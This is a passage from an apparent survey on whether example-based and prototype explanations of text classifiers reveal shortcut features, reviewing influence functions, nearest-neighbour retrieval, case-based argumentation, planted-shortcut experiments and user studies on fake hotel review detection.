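A prototype for a whole document mixes many features, so later methods use smaller units. *Learning to Explain* (2025) describes a sentence-level model that serves as a readable stand-in for a large language model used as a classifier. It encodes every training sentence, clusters them to get the initial prototypes, and labels each prototype with its nearest training sentence. For a new text, it compares each sentence with every prototype by cosine similarity, and a linear classifier turns the similarities into scores for that sentence. The sum of the sentence scores gives the prediction.

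Because the scores are summed, a reader can see exactly how much each sentence contributed, much as PLR shows the contribution of each pattern. But the explanation is exact only for the stand-in, so the prototypes will not show a shortcut that the large model relies on if the stand-in has not copied it.

*ProtoSiTex* (2025) splits sentences into smaller parts, finds prototypes by clustering these parts without using the labels, and then trains a classifier with the document labels. It is intended for texts that can have several labels at once, such as a review that covers both price and service. Shorter units narrow down where a cue might be. But clusters formed without labels group common patterns in the texts, so a rare phrase that strongly predicts a label may not get its own prototype.

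*Prototype Language Models* (2026) puts prototypes inside a language model that generates text. Each prototype has a fixed effect on the scores of possible next words, and a user can inspect the training passages that activate it. A user can also test a prototype's role directly by switching it off or strengthening it and observing the change in the output. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, writes a short name and description for each prototype, which the paper presents only as summaries of surface behaviour.

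### Past cases that argue over a new one

AA-CBR (abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning) combines example-based and argument-based explanations. Its arguments are past cases with known outcomes, and each case is a set of factors. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) describes the general scheme, in which more specific cases attack less specific ones. The least specific argument is a default that gives the outcome when nothing else applies. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) applies the method to images and treats each case as an exception to the cases it attacks.

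For example, when the cases are hotel reviews, the factors can be the patterns each review matches, and the default can be "truthful". One past review matches only "Chicago" and is fake, so it attacks the default. Another matches "Chicago" and "bathroom" and is truthful, so it attacks the fake one. A new review attacks every past review that matches a pattern the new one lacks, because those cases are considered irrelevant to it.

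If the new review matches "Chicago", "bathroom" and "luxury", both past cases are relevant. Nothing attacks the genuine review, so it stands and defeats the fake one. This leaves the default with no surviving attacker, so the prediction is "truthful". If the new review matches only "Chicago" and "luxury", it attacks the genuine review because that review contains "bathroom". The fake review then survives and defeats the default, so the prediction is "deceptive". The procedure accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments they attack, and repeats. Argumentation researchers call the resulting set of accepted arguments the grounded extension.

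AA-CBR's structure resembles that of AXPLR, which also orders its arguments by specificity and has a default argument. But AA-CBR has no weights, so one past case can overturn the rest. In the last example, adding one genuine review that matches "Chicago" and "luxury" would change the prediction to "truthful". *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) gives a similar example, in which an added case limits where an earlier one applies. The basic version of AA-CBR also assumes that no two cases have the same factors and different outcomes, which is unlikely in a large collection of texts.

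Long lists of patterns are another obstacle. An average hotel review matches about 18 of the 200 patterns in PLR, and a past review is relevant only if the new one matches all of its patterns. That would seldom happen, so the default would decide most predictions. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) uses the splits of a decision tree to reduce the features to a more useful set. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) uses language models for cases that nobody has reduced to factors, with loan applications as its example. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) lets cases support one another as well as attack.

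AA-CBR can display its explanation as a dispute tree, which starts with one argument, then shows what attacks it and what attacks those attackers. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, DEAr also presents its training examples in a dispute tree. AA-CBR's tree shows the actual grounds for the prediction because the cases and their attacks are the classifier. Running AA-CBR on PLR's training texts would explain a second classifier rather than PLR, and the two might disagree.

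Unlike a list of similar texts, a dispute tree identifies the pattern that changed the outcome. *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (2024) specifies that, when several cases could attack another, the attack comes from the one that differs from it least. The fake review that matches "Chicago" and the genuine one that matches "Chicago" and "bathroom" differ only in "bathroom", so the tree shows that this pattern changed the outcome. A reader could then ask whether mentioning a bathroom is a good reason to believe a review.

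## How well do examples and prototypes detect shortcuts?

A retrieved training text has many features, and nothing in it shows which of them affected the model's prediction. Suppose a classifier labels a hotel review fake. The review contains exaggerated praise, which is a legitimate cue, and the word "Chicago", which is a shortcut. The explanation returns two fake training reviews that also contain both. The reader cannot tell whether the model relied on the praise, the city name, or both.

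### The same examples from two different models

Suppose two PLR models each have a bias of −0.7. The first gives "Chicago" a weight of 1.2 and exaggerated praise a weight of 0, and the second swaps these weights. Their training collections differ, but both include the two fake reviews. None of the three reviews matches any other pattern.

Both models give all three reviews a logit of 0.5, or a 0.622 probability of being fake. The simplified influence score, which multiplies the two prediction errors by the number of shared patterns, is therefore 0.29 for each training review under either model. A nearest-neighbour search also ranks the two training reviews equally. The explanations are identical even though one model depends entirely on the shortcut and the other doesn't use it.

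Two training reviews distinguish the models. One mentions Chicago without exaggerated praise, and the other has exaggerated praise without mentioning Chicago. The table shows the probability of "fake" under each model.

| Cues in the training review | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| "Chicago" and exaggerated praise | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| "Chicago" only | 0.622 | 0.332 |
| Exaggerated praise only | 0.332 | 0.622 |

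The models' outputs for these reviews differ, so the display has to show the model's probability beside each example. If both contrasting reviews are fake, the praise review has an influence score of 0.25 under the first model and the Chicago review only 0.14, because the model fits the praise review worse. A reader who saw only these scores and assumed the higher one indicated the cue the model uses would choose the wrong cue.

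A list of top-ranked examples will often leave out such a pair, because reviews that share both cues tend to rank above reviews that share only one. A program would have to search for the pair specifically. If the two cues always occur together in the training data, no such pair exists, and separating the cues requires newly written texts.

### Word overlap among influential examples

Han and colleagues used influence functions to look for a known shortcut in natural language inference, the rule that a hypothesis follows from the premise if it repeats the premise's words. They merged MNLI's neutral and contradiction labels into "non-entailment" before training BERT, then tested the model on 30 pairs from HANS, a diagnostic dataset in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Half the HANS pairs are entailments and half are not, so word overlap does not predict the right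 answer.

For each test pair, they computed the influence of every training pair and fitted a quadratic curve to influence and word overlap. A high positive coefficient on the squared term means that overlap is greatest among the training pairs with the strongest influence, whether for or against the prediction. They expected a coefficient of zero for an irrelevant feature. They also tested 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, and turned entailment pairs from HANS into non-entailments by adding "not" to the hypothesis.

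| Test pairs | Coefficient for word overlap (× 10⁻³) | Coefficient for negation (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, model predicts entailment | 3.28 | – |
| HANS, model predicts non-entailment | 3.30 | – |
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 0.65 | – |
| HANS entailments, as written | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| HANS entailments, with "not" added | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Han and colleagues concluded that the model relies on overlap for HANS pairs and much less for ordinary ones, and that overlap and negation compete when a pair contains both. But these figures also fit the explanation that influence favours training pairs that resemble the test pair. HANS pairs have complete overlap, so training pairs with high overlap rank highest. Adding "not" to the test pair raises the ranking of training pairs with negation.

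The almost equal coefficients in the first two rows give reason for caution. If the model's rule is that overlap means entailment, overlap should play a different part when the model predicts non-entailment. Han and colleagues take the match as evidence that the model still recognises the overlap in those cases. That may be so, but a model can recognise a feature without basing its prediction on it. A comparison with a model that ignores overlap would settle the matter, because a high coefficient for that model would be a false positive.

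Han and colleagues caution that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model exploited it. It may not even be necessary, because the curvature term can lower the rank of the many texts that support a common shortcut.

### Colour words among the nearest neighbours

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, retrieved the training pairs closest to a test pair in BERT's last layer. After training on 1,666 SNLI pairs, BERT wrongly judged that a premise about a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air contradicted the hypothesis that his feet are not touching the ground. The four nearest training pairs were all contradictions and all mentioned colours. Rajani and colleagues inferred that BERT had learned to associate colours with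 contradiction. LIME, the word-scoring method, then ranked the colour words among the most important in the test pair.

All four neighbours are pairs that contain both "purple" and "black" and describe what people are wearing. They are therefore consistent with at least three shortcuts: colour words in general, those two colours in particular, or clothing. The word scores from LIME support the first, since the test pair contains neither "purple" nor "black", but the neighbours alone do not show whether the shortcut is colours or clothing.

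Rajani and colleagues also trained BERT on a larger version of the data, for which crowd workers had edited sentences slightly to change the correct label. These edits were meant to weaken shortcuts. The retrained model classified the jumping man correctly but made a new mistake. It labelled as a contradiction a hypothesis that one man is dressed up for a night out while the other is not. All four nearest neighbours of this pair had "not" in the hypothesis, and three were labelled contradiction. Rajani and colleagues concluded that the edited data had led the model to link "not" with contradiction. In support, they report that its accuracy on entailment pairs with negation was 10 per cent lower than the original model's.

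The neighbours alone would not justify that conclusion. After retraining, the four nearest neighbours of the jumping-man example also had negated hypotheses, such as "The people are not standing", but all four were labelled entailment. A reader who saw only these neighbours could infer the opposite rule. Only the fall in accuracy, measured over many pairs, showed which label the model associated with negation.

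Rajani and colleagues showed that neighbours matter to the model as a group. When they removed the tenth of the training pairs that appeared most often as neighbours and retrained BERT, its accuracy fell by 4.6 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent when they removed a random tenth. This supports the choice of texts but does not show which feature of those texts the model learned from.

They chose the colour and negation cases after inspecting the model's errors, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often the method raises false alarms. They did measure false alarms when using neighbours to find wrongly labelled training texts. They deliberately mislabelled 10 per cent of the training pairs and flagged pairs whose label disagreed with the model in a certain way. Of the flagged pairs, 84 per cent were mislabelled, and the method found 73 per cent of all the mislabelled pairs. They could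 calculate these rates only because they had planted the errors.

### Highlighting words inside the examples

When a retrieved text doesn't show which of its words mattered, a second method can mark them. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) calls this training-feature attribution. The method first finds training texts that are influential for a prediction, or simply similar to the test text, and then scores their words. One version measures how slightly changing each word would affect the training text's influence. To summarise many texts, the method takes the top-scoring word from each of the most and least influential training texts and counts how often each word appears.

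They first tested this on film reviews that contain a numerical rating, such as "8/10". If the task is to judge sentiment from the prose, the rating is a shortcut. They trained a BERT classifier on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that all contained a rating. Deleting the rating changed 9 per cent of the predictions. Replacing it with 10 minus the original rating changed 34 per cent, and replacing it with the opposite extreme changed 38 per cent, so the model clearly used the ratings. They counted an explanation as a hit if its top five words included a number from 1 to 10.

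The second test used HANS pairs that the model had wrongly classified as entailments. An explanation counted as a hit if the top word in a retrieved training pair occurred in both the premise and the hypothesis. Highlighting words in the test pair would be pointless, because every word of a HANS hypothesis is also in its premise.

| Explanation | Found the rating | Found the word overlap |
|---|---|---|
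| Random words | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Words in the test text, by gradient | 64.0% | – |
| Words in the test text, by integrated gradients | 78.0% | – |
| Influential examples, all words equal | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| Influential examples, words by gradient | 98.0% | 37.9% |
| Influential examples, words by integrated gradients | 78.0% | 39.5% |
| Similar examples, words by gradient | 84.0% | 71.6% |
| Similar examples, words by integrated gradients | 53.0% | 80.9% |
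| Similar examples, words by a separate classifier | 99.0% | – |

Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real text. The separate classifier in the last row learns to distinguish the closest training texts from the most distant ones by their words, and its largest weights become the explanation.

Influential examples scored zero because the summary counted all words equally, which let common words such as "the" crowd out the ratings. A person who scanned the same reviews might well notice that most of them contained a score out of ten.

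No combination in the table came first on both tests. Influential examples with gradient scores found the rating in 98 per cent of cases but the word overlap in only 37.9 per cent, so success with one shortcut is weak evidence of success with another. Two of the methods listed a rating for 98 or 99 of the 100 reviews, although reversing the rating changed at most 38 predictions. The remaining hits aren't all false alarms, since a rating can affect the probability without changing the label. But the explanations don't show whether the rating was decisive or a minor factor in a given review. Every test text contained the shortcut, so the tests could not measure how often the methods would flag a rating that the model ignored.

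Pezeshkpour and colleagues then looked for unknown shortcuts in a dataset of tweets labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. The influential examples differed between correct and incorrect predictions, but the researchers couldn't identify anything wrong by reading them. Highlighting words inside those examples produced a short list: "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". To check the list, they masked each word and counted how many predictions changed.

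Masking a random word changed 1.8 per cent of the predictions. Masking "!" changed 7.6 per cent, "@" 10.5 per cent and "white" 33.3 per cent. The result for "!" is good evidence of a shortcut, because removing an exclamation mark seldom makes an offensive tweet acceptable. The result for "white" is much weaker evidence, because "white trash" is an insult and masking "white" may remove the offence, in which case the model is right to change its prediction.

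Examples did better without highlighting in BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. When the model wrongly answered a question of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential training questions tended to have the same form. Pezeshkpour and colleagues then reworded the test questions. Changing them to "Is X and Y the same?" changed 10 per cent of the answers, though it should have changed none, and changing them to "Is X different from Y?" changed 23 per cent, though it should have changed all of them. The model's answers evidently depended too little on what the question meant. As they acknowledge, the question form is not associated with either answer in the training data, so this is not a shortcut in the usual sense. The examples revealed the shared question form, which no single highlighted word would have shown, but it was the rewording that revealed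 the model's insensitivity to meaning.

### Planting a shortcut to get a known answer

In all these studies, the researchers had to infer what the model used. Bastings and colleagues avoided this by planting shortcuts in three collections: short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented tokens absent from the original texts, inserted them into copies of some texts, and labelled each copy according to its token. These copies made each collection 20 per cent larger.

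The researchers planted three types of shortcut. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, a token determines the label only if another particular token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token was informative alone.

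Two checks show that the model uses the shortcut. Models trained on the enlarged collection scored at least 99.7 per cent on test texts whose labels depend only on the planted tokens, while models trained on the original collection scored 50 per cent, no better than chance. Average accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the usual test would not have revealed the shortcut.

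A faithful word-scoring method should then rank the planted tokens highest. Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of planted tokens among the top one or two words, depending on the size of the shortcut. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the nine combinations of collection and shortcut. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word.

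| Method of scoring words | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies of each text | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The best method for BERT was unreliable for the LSTM, and a method that found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM could miss most two-token ones. These failures affect combined explanations too. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single-token shortcuts in short film reviews with an accuracy of only 12 to 13 per cent, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to averaging the gradient's components instead of measuring its length.

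The table also casts doubt on a comparison by Han and colleagues, who found that influential examples and word scores agreed on film reviews but not on inference, and suggested that examples may suit inference better. They computed word scores by multiplying the gradient by the input, the weakest method for BERT in the table. The disagreement may therefore come from poor word scores, so it does not show that the examples were right.

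The same protocol suits example-based explanations because the experimenter also knows which training texts contain the planted cue. The copies make up a sixth of the enlarged collection and are split about evenly between the two labels. For a single-token shortcut, roughly one training text in 12 therefore has the same token as a given test text. If an explanation shows ten texts, fewer than one would contain that token by chance on average, so nine out of ten would clearly show that the explanation had picked up the shortcut.

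To measure false alarms, a study can train a control model on a collection in which the planted token occurs just as often but equally with both labels. The model trained on the original collection can't serve as this control, because none of its training texts contain the token and no explanation could retrieve one that does. A model gains nothing from a token balanced across labels, but a nearest-neighbour search might still retrieve texts that contain it, because any shared word can make two texts similar. Each of these texts would be a false alarm. Only the difference in how often the explanation retrieves such texts for the shortcut model and for the control shows how well it reveals reliance on the token. PLR would probably produce no false alarms, because GrASP would drop a token with no information gain, whereas a neural model's representation has no such filter.

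The design can also be applied to shortcuts that word highlighting cannot show, such as the formal and casual wording that Zhou and colleagues planted. An experimenter can count how many of the retrieved texts are formal. Zhou and colleagues also varied how strongly the wording was linked to the label by changing the probability of planting it, so the experimenter could repeat the count at each strength.

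Sindlinger and colleagues' 2026 study of influence scores used a similar design, but it tested models that generate text instead of classifying it, so it does not give a detection rate for shortcuts in classifiers.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, and included influence rankings among the methods they tested. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with the same class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut made it assign more than 85 per cent of other images to that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10 per cent.

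When a test image contained the signal, the faulty model's top-ranked training images contained it more often, even when the signal was the blur. An auditor could detect the shortcut this way, but only by choosing an image with the signal and knowing to look for it in the results. For test images without the signal, a statistical comparison of the rankings could not distinguish the faulty models from the sound ones.

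The comparison used a crude measure, the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. This measure can make a faulty model look good. If the tag goes with one class, a tagged hand retrieves other tagged hands, nearly all from that class, so the share is high. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the measure may give "illusory confidence". The rankings of faulty and sound models also looked alike on images with the signal, but the measure does not record whether a sound model's top images contained the tag, so it cannot identify false alarms.

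The false-alarm results for highlighting are clearer. Adebayo and colleagues compared each highlighted image with an ideal one that marked only the tag, scoring a perfect match as 1. For the hand X-rays, simple gradients scored 0.65 with the faulty model and 0.56 with the sound one. For the dog photographs, they scored 0.71 with the faulty model and 0.76 with the sound one, which would have given an auditor slightly more reason to suspect the model that did not use the tag.

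These numbers do not apply to text. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, and they calculated influence on a simpler linear model trained to imitate each network. The outputs of the two models had a correlation of 0.87. For PLR, an auditor can calculate influence on the actual classifier, but still needs to choose the right test text. If a review does not mention Chicago, the method retrieves training reviews because of the review's other patterns, and any mention of the city among them is incidental. If a cue occurs in 1 per cent of texts, an auditor who reads explanations for 20 random texts has an 18 per cent chance of including at least one that contains it.

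Starting from the model's errors, as Rajani and colleagues did, makes detecting a shortcut more likely, because a shortcut causes errors on texts where it points to the wrong label. This only works if the test texts include such cases, and texts from the same source as the training data may contain very few. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a suitable set of test texts the biggest limitation of their approach.

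A reader can spot the word "Chicago" in a retrieved review as easily as a tag on an X-ray. Formal wording is harder to spot, like a blurred background, and a reader who isn't thinking about style may never notice it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, and its subtitle says that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the user does not know the spurious signal. Adebayo and colleagues could not make that comparison directly because they judged highlighting by image similarity and rankings by the share of classes. Any test that compares a faulty model with a sound one still uses information that a real auditor lacks, since an auditor usually has only one model and does not know whether it is faulty.

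### What a prototype looks like and what it matches

Prototype explanations rely on the assumption that an input is close to a prototype because of features a person can see in both. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption on ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. They trained it to recognise 200 species of bird.

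In the first experiment, the researchers added noise to pictures that was too faint for people to see. In one picture, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head before the change but the stomach afterwards, with an even higher similarity score. The network still named the right species. The researchers had searched for noise that would do this, so the experiment shows that the match can go wrong but not how often it does with ordinary pictures.

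The second experiment in effect planted a shortcut. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the pictures of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 alone. The compression marks are hard for people to see, but the network could use them to narrow its choice to half of the species. With compressed test pictures, the prototypes matched strongly and in sensible places. When the same pictures were uncompressed, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell, so the network had been using the compression marks. The explanation failed at the first stage, disclosure, because it showed parts of birds, and a reader could have studied every prototype without finding the cue.

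Text classifiers can use equally inconspicuous cues, such as leftover formatting, a publisher's house style or the length of a text. Suppose most propaganda sentences in a collection come from one outlet with a distinctive style. In a prototype network like Das and colleagues', a new sentence could be close to a propaganda prototype because of its style, while the reader notices a loaded phrase in the prototype. To separate the effect of style from that of the phrase, an experimenter could rewrite the new sentence in a neutral style, keep its loaded phrase, and see whether its distance to the prototype changes.

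A prototype network has no built-in protection against shortcuts. If the word "Chicago" predicts a review's label, grouping reviews by that word can lower all three parts of the training loss that Das and colleagues used.

*Robust Text Classification* (2023) examines a related question, whether prototype networks stay accurate when someone tampers with the input. It reports accuracy on news stories, encyclopedia entries and film reviews altered by automatic attacks, for instance by swapping words for near-synonyms or adding typos. Accuracy depended heavily on the attack. In one set of results for the news stories, it ranged from 53.2 to 85.8 per cent across five attacks.

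Resisting such attacks is not the same as being free of shortcuts. A model that relies on "honestly" will pass whenever the attack leaves that word alone, and a formal style can survive many swapped words and typing errors. A model without shortcuts can also fail if it doesn't recognise a misspelt word that matters. It would answer the question more directly to run the reversed test of Zhou and colleagues on an ordinary network and a prototype network, and compare how far each one's accuracy falls.

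## Do people recognise the shortcuts they are shown?

An explanation can show a shortcut clearly and still fail, because readers may mistake the shortcut for a good reason. To find out how often this happens, an experimenter would have to show people explanations of a model with a known shortcut and ask them whether anything is wrong. Most experiments on text classifiers have instead measured how closely an explanation's scores agree with human judgement, or how well people do the classifier's task with the help of an explanation. Either measure can give good results even if nobody notices the shortcut.

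### Agreement between scores and people

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested whether AXPLR's scores are more plausible than those of the flat explanation (FLX). They used 500 text messages and 500 clothes reviews for which PLR gave its chosen class a probability above 0.9, to rule out an unsure model or an ambiguous text as the cause of an odd explanation. They left out the hotel reviews because people are bad at spotting fake ones (about 55 per cent accuracy in an earlier study), so their opinions of the evidence would be unreliable.

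Crowd workers then rated the patterns. They saw a description of a pattern, up to five phrases it matched in the training data, or the one phrase it matched in the text. They answered on a scale from "definitely negative" (−2) to "definitely positive" (2), with "not sure" counting as 0. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni averaged the five answers to each question and correlated the averages with the scores in the explanations. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.

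The table gives the correlations for ratings based on sample phrases. "Direct" arguments are those linked directly to the default argument, which are the ones a shallow explanation can list.

| Scores compared with the ratings | Clothes reviews | Text messages |
|---|---|---|
| FLX | 0.525 | 0.175 |
| Top-down, direct arguments, base scores | 0.491 | 0.533 |
| Top-down, direct arguments, strengths | 0.693 | 0.462 |
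| Top-down, all arguments, strengths | 0.503 | 0.100 |
| Bottom-up, direct arguments, base scores | 0.466 | −0.005 |
| Bottom-up, direct arguments, strengths | 0.621 | 0.175 |
| Bottom-up, all arguments, strengths | 0.627 | 0.308 |

For the clothes reviews, both arrangements beat FLX because they adjust the scores rather than because of which patterns they show. The same direct arguments with their original weights do slightly worse than FLX. The top-down arrangement also loses its advantage when every argument in the graph counts, probably because its most specific patterns keep their unadjusted weights. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore recommend the bottom-up arrangement for deep explanations.

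The results for text messages are mixed. Base scores beat strengths in the top-down arrangement, and the bottom-up strengths of the direct arguments do no better than FLX. But the raters' agreement on sample phrases was only 0.07, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.30 for the clothes reviews. Words such as "call", "win" and "mobile" appear in both spam and ordinary messages, and the raters had little basis for judging a phrase out of context. An average of five such answers is mostly noise, so these correlations are weak evidence for or against any of the methods.

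### Why agreement is the wrong target for shortcuts

A high correlation means the explanation gives large scores to the patterns that people consider strong evidence, so a faithful explanation gets a lower correlation when it shows a shortcut that people consider irrelevant. Suppose a clothing-review classifier uses four legitimate patterns and the word "honestly". The numbers below are invented.

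| Pattern | Average human rating | Explanation that shows the shortcut | Explanation that hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "love it" | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "comfortable" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "too tight" | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "worthless" | −2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| "honestly" | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Correlation with the ratings | | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The explanation that conceals the model's strongest cue gets the perfect score. AXPLR's advantage could come from hiding shortcuts, but it may well come from correcting misleading weights like the one for "better" in the sausage sentence, and the correlation is consistent with both.

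Shortcuts that people find plausible cause the opposite error. Most people would call "8/10" positive on its own, but such ratings were the shortcut in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' film reviews. An explanation that lists the rating would match people's judgement, and this would count as a success under the correlation. The restriction to confident predictions doesn't help either, because a strong shortcut can itself make a model confident.

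The ratings could still be useful if someone looked at the disagreements instead of averaging over them. In the invented example, "honestly" stands out as a pattern with a large weight and a neutral rating. But an average of 0 can mean that people found the phrase irrelevant, that they needed more context, or that some said positive and others negative. The spam words would probably get many neutral averages because people needed more context. Asking "Should this phrase affect the decision at all?" would separate irrelevance from doubt, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked only which class the phrase was evidence for. They also asked about patterns and phrases one at a time, so they did not test how readers react to an explanation.

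### Learning to spot fake hotel reviews

In their other experiment with people, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did show complete explanations. They recruited 100 crowd workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each worker first judged ten reviews without help. In a tutorial, they then guessed the answer for each of ten more reviews before seeing the right answer, the model's prediction and an explanation. Finally, they judged the original ten reviews again without help, and once more with the explanations but not the predictions. Workers earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer.

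Each participant saw one of four types of explanation, with 25 people per type. One type highlighted the ten most important words according to a linear classifier over single words. The other three types, FLX, shallow AXPLR and deep AXPLR, explained PLR. Both AXPLR versions used the bottom-up arrangement. The table gives average scores out of ten.

| Explanation | Before the tutorial | After it, without help | After it, with explanations | The model itself |
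|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 5.68 | 5.12 | 6.56 | 9.40 |
| FLX | 5.64 | 5.68 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| Shallow AXPLR | 5.40 | 5.60 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| Deep AXPLR | 5.24 | 5.44 | 6.76 | 8.20 |

The tutorial alone produced no significant improvement. People improved significantly when they could see explanations, but the type of explanation made no significant difference. The groups were small and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of roughly one point either way. The experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for AXPLR or FLX.

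Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that AXPLR did not stand out because people can do the task by learning and applying useful patterns without knowing why they work, so the explanations don't need to be plausible. That is a fair account, and it also means the result can't show whether people recognise shortcuts. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so shortcuts are useful patterns in this task. Someone who saw "Chicago" highlighted but ignored it, having decided that a city's name is no reason to call a review fake, would probably have scored lower than someone who relied on it.

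At the end, participants described how they had told the reviews apart. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni published some answers from people who had scored at least eight with the explanations. Several had turned the model's cues into rules. One person, who scored ten, took brackets as a sign of a genuine review and "my" close to "I" as a sign of a fake. Others were suspicious of reviews that named the city or the hotel. One person in the deep AXPLR group trusted reviews that said "location" instead of naming the city, and "we" instead of "I".

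These answers show that people noticed the cues, so the explanations did disclose them. But the answers are hand-picked, so they don't show how common such rules were, and they include some confusion. In the deep AXPLR group, most answers that mention naming the city treat it as a sign of a fake review, but one person who scored nine took repeated city names as a sign of a genuine one.

Nobody asked the participants whether the model had good reasons for its predictions. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest only that AXPLR could also be useful for debugging, and neither experiment tested this.

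### Where the hotel reviews came from

Whether the participants had learned real signs of deception or shortcuts depends on how the reviews got their labels. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) built the positive half of the collection in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. For the genuine reviews, they took all 6,977 reviews of the 20 most-reviewed Chicago hotels on TripAdvisor. They discarded reviews that had fewer than five stars, were not in English, were shorter than 150 characters or came from first-time reviewers, whom they thought more likely to be spammers. They then picked 20 reviews for each hotel from the remaining 2,124.

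The 400 fake reviews came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker received the name and website of one hotel and had to imagine working in its marketing department, for a boss who wanted a realistic, favourable review written as if by a customer. The workers all lived in the United States, could submit only one review each, and earned a dollar for it. They took eight minutes on average.

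According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), the 400 fake reviews in the negative half also came from Mechanical Turk, while the 400 genuine ones came from Expedia, Hotels.com, Orbitz, Priceline, TripAdvisor and Yelp.

Ott and colleagues took precautions against some shortcuts. They chose genuine reviews with the same length distribution as the fakes, which makes length a poor cue in the positive half. They also tested their classifiers on hotels absent from the training data, so a model could not succeed by memorising facts about one hotel. Testing on new hotels does not stop a classifier from using the word "Chicago" as a shortcut, because every hotel is in that city.

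In their best classifier, the words with the largest weights towards "fake" were "chicago", "my" and "hotel", with "luxury", "hilton", "vacation", "i" and "husband" lower down the list. Brackets, a dollar sign, "floor", "bathroom", "small" and "location" pointed to a genuine review. The participants later described rules based on much the same cues.

Ott and colleagues read the differences in wording between real and fake hotel reviews as signs of invention. Psychological research suggests that accounts of real experiences contain more sensory and concrete detail than imagined ones, and that liars have trouble with spatial information. Someone who has stayed at a hotel can mention the small bathroom and the floor, while someone who hasn't will fall back on the reason for the trip, the husband who came along, and the city. On this reading, a classifier that uses "bathroom" relies on a cue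 that would also apply to fake reviews elsewhere.

But the labels also separate two groups of writers who worked under different conditions. Crowd workers wrote the fake reviews with access to the hotel's website, which could be the source of words such as "luxury", "spa" and the hotel's full name. The genuine positive reviews came from people who had reviewed before, and their brackets and dollar signs may reflect the habits of practised reviewers rather than honesty. In that case, the classifier would be more likely to label a truthful review as fake if it came from a first-time reviewer who never uses brackets.

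The use of "I" somewhat supports this second reading. Earlier studies found that liars use the first person singular less often, supposedly to distance themselves from the lie, but the fake hotel reviews use it more often than the genuine ones. Ott and colleagues speculate that the writers stressed their own presence to seem credible. If so, the cue depends on the writing assignment, and other kinds of fake reviews might not show it or might even show the opposite.

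The two readings can both be partly right, and whether a cue counts as a shortcut could depend on what the classifier is for. A professional forger might well work from the hotel's website too, and then the website's vocabulary would be fair evidence of a fake. Collecting genuine and fake reviews from the same kind of person would help to separate the readings. For example, crowd workers who had really stayed at a hotel could write genuine reviews for the same pay as those who wrote the fakes. If brackets no longer pointed to the genuine reviews, they had reflected who wrote the reviews rather than whether the reviews were genuine.

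The participants could not settle this. An explanation shows that "Chicago" counts towards "fake", but it leaves out the facts that make the cue suspect, such as the restriction to one city and the website given to the writers. One participant nevertheless explained the repeated use of "Chicago" as an attempt to be picked up by search engines, although Ott and colleagues' account of the writers' instructions mentions no such aim.

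### How people make sense of an odd cue

Such invented reasons seem to be common. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, the study on which Lertvittayakumorn and Toni modelled their experiment, Lai, Liu and Tan watched 16 engineering students learn to detect fake hotel reviews while thinking aloud. Twelve of them learned from reviews that highlighted in colour the words the classifier relied on. All twelve were confused about why certain words pointed to one class or the other, and made up reasons that helped them remember. Seven relied on memory or pattern matching to judge new reviews. One recited that "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive", and complained of finding no "rhyme or reason" in the words.

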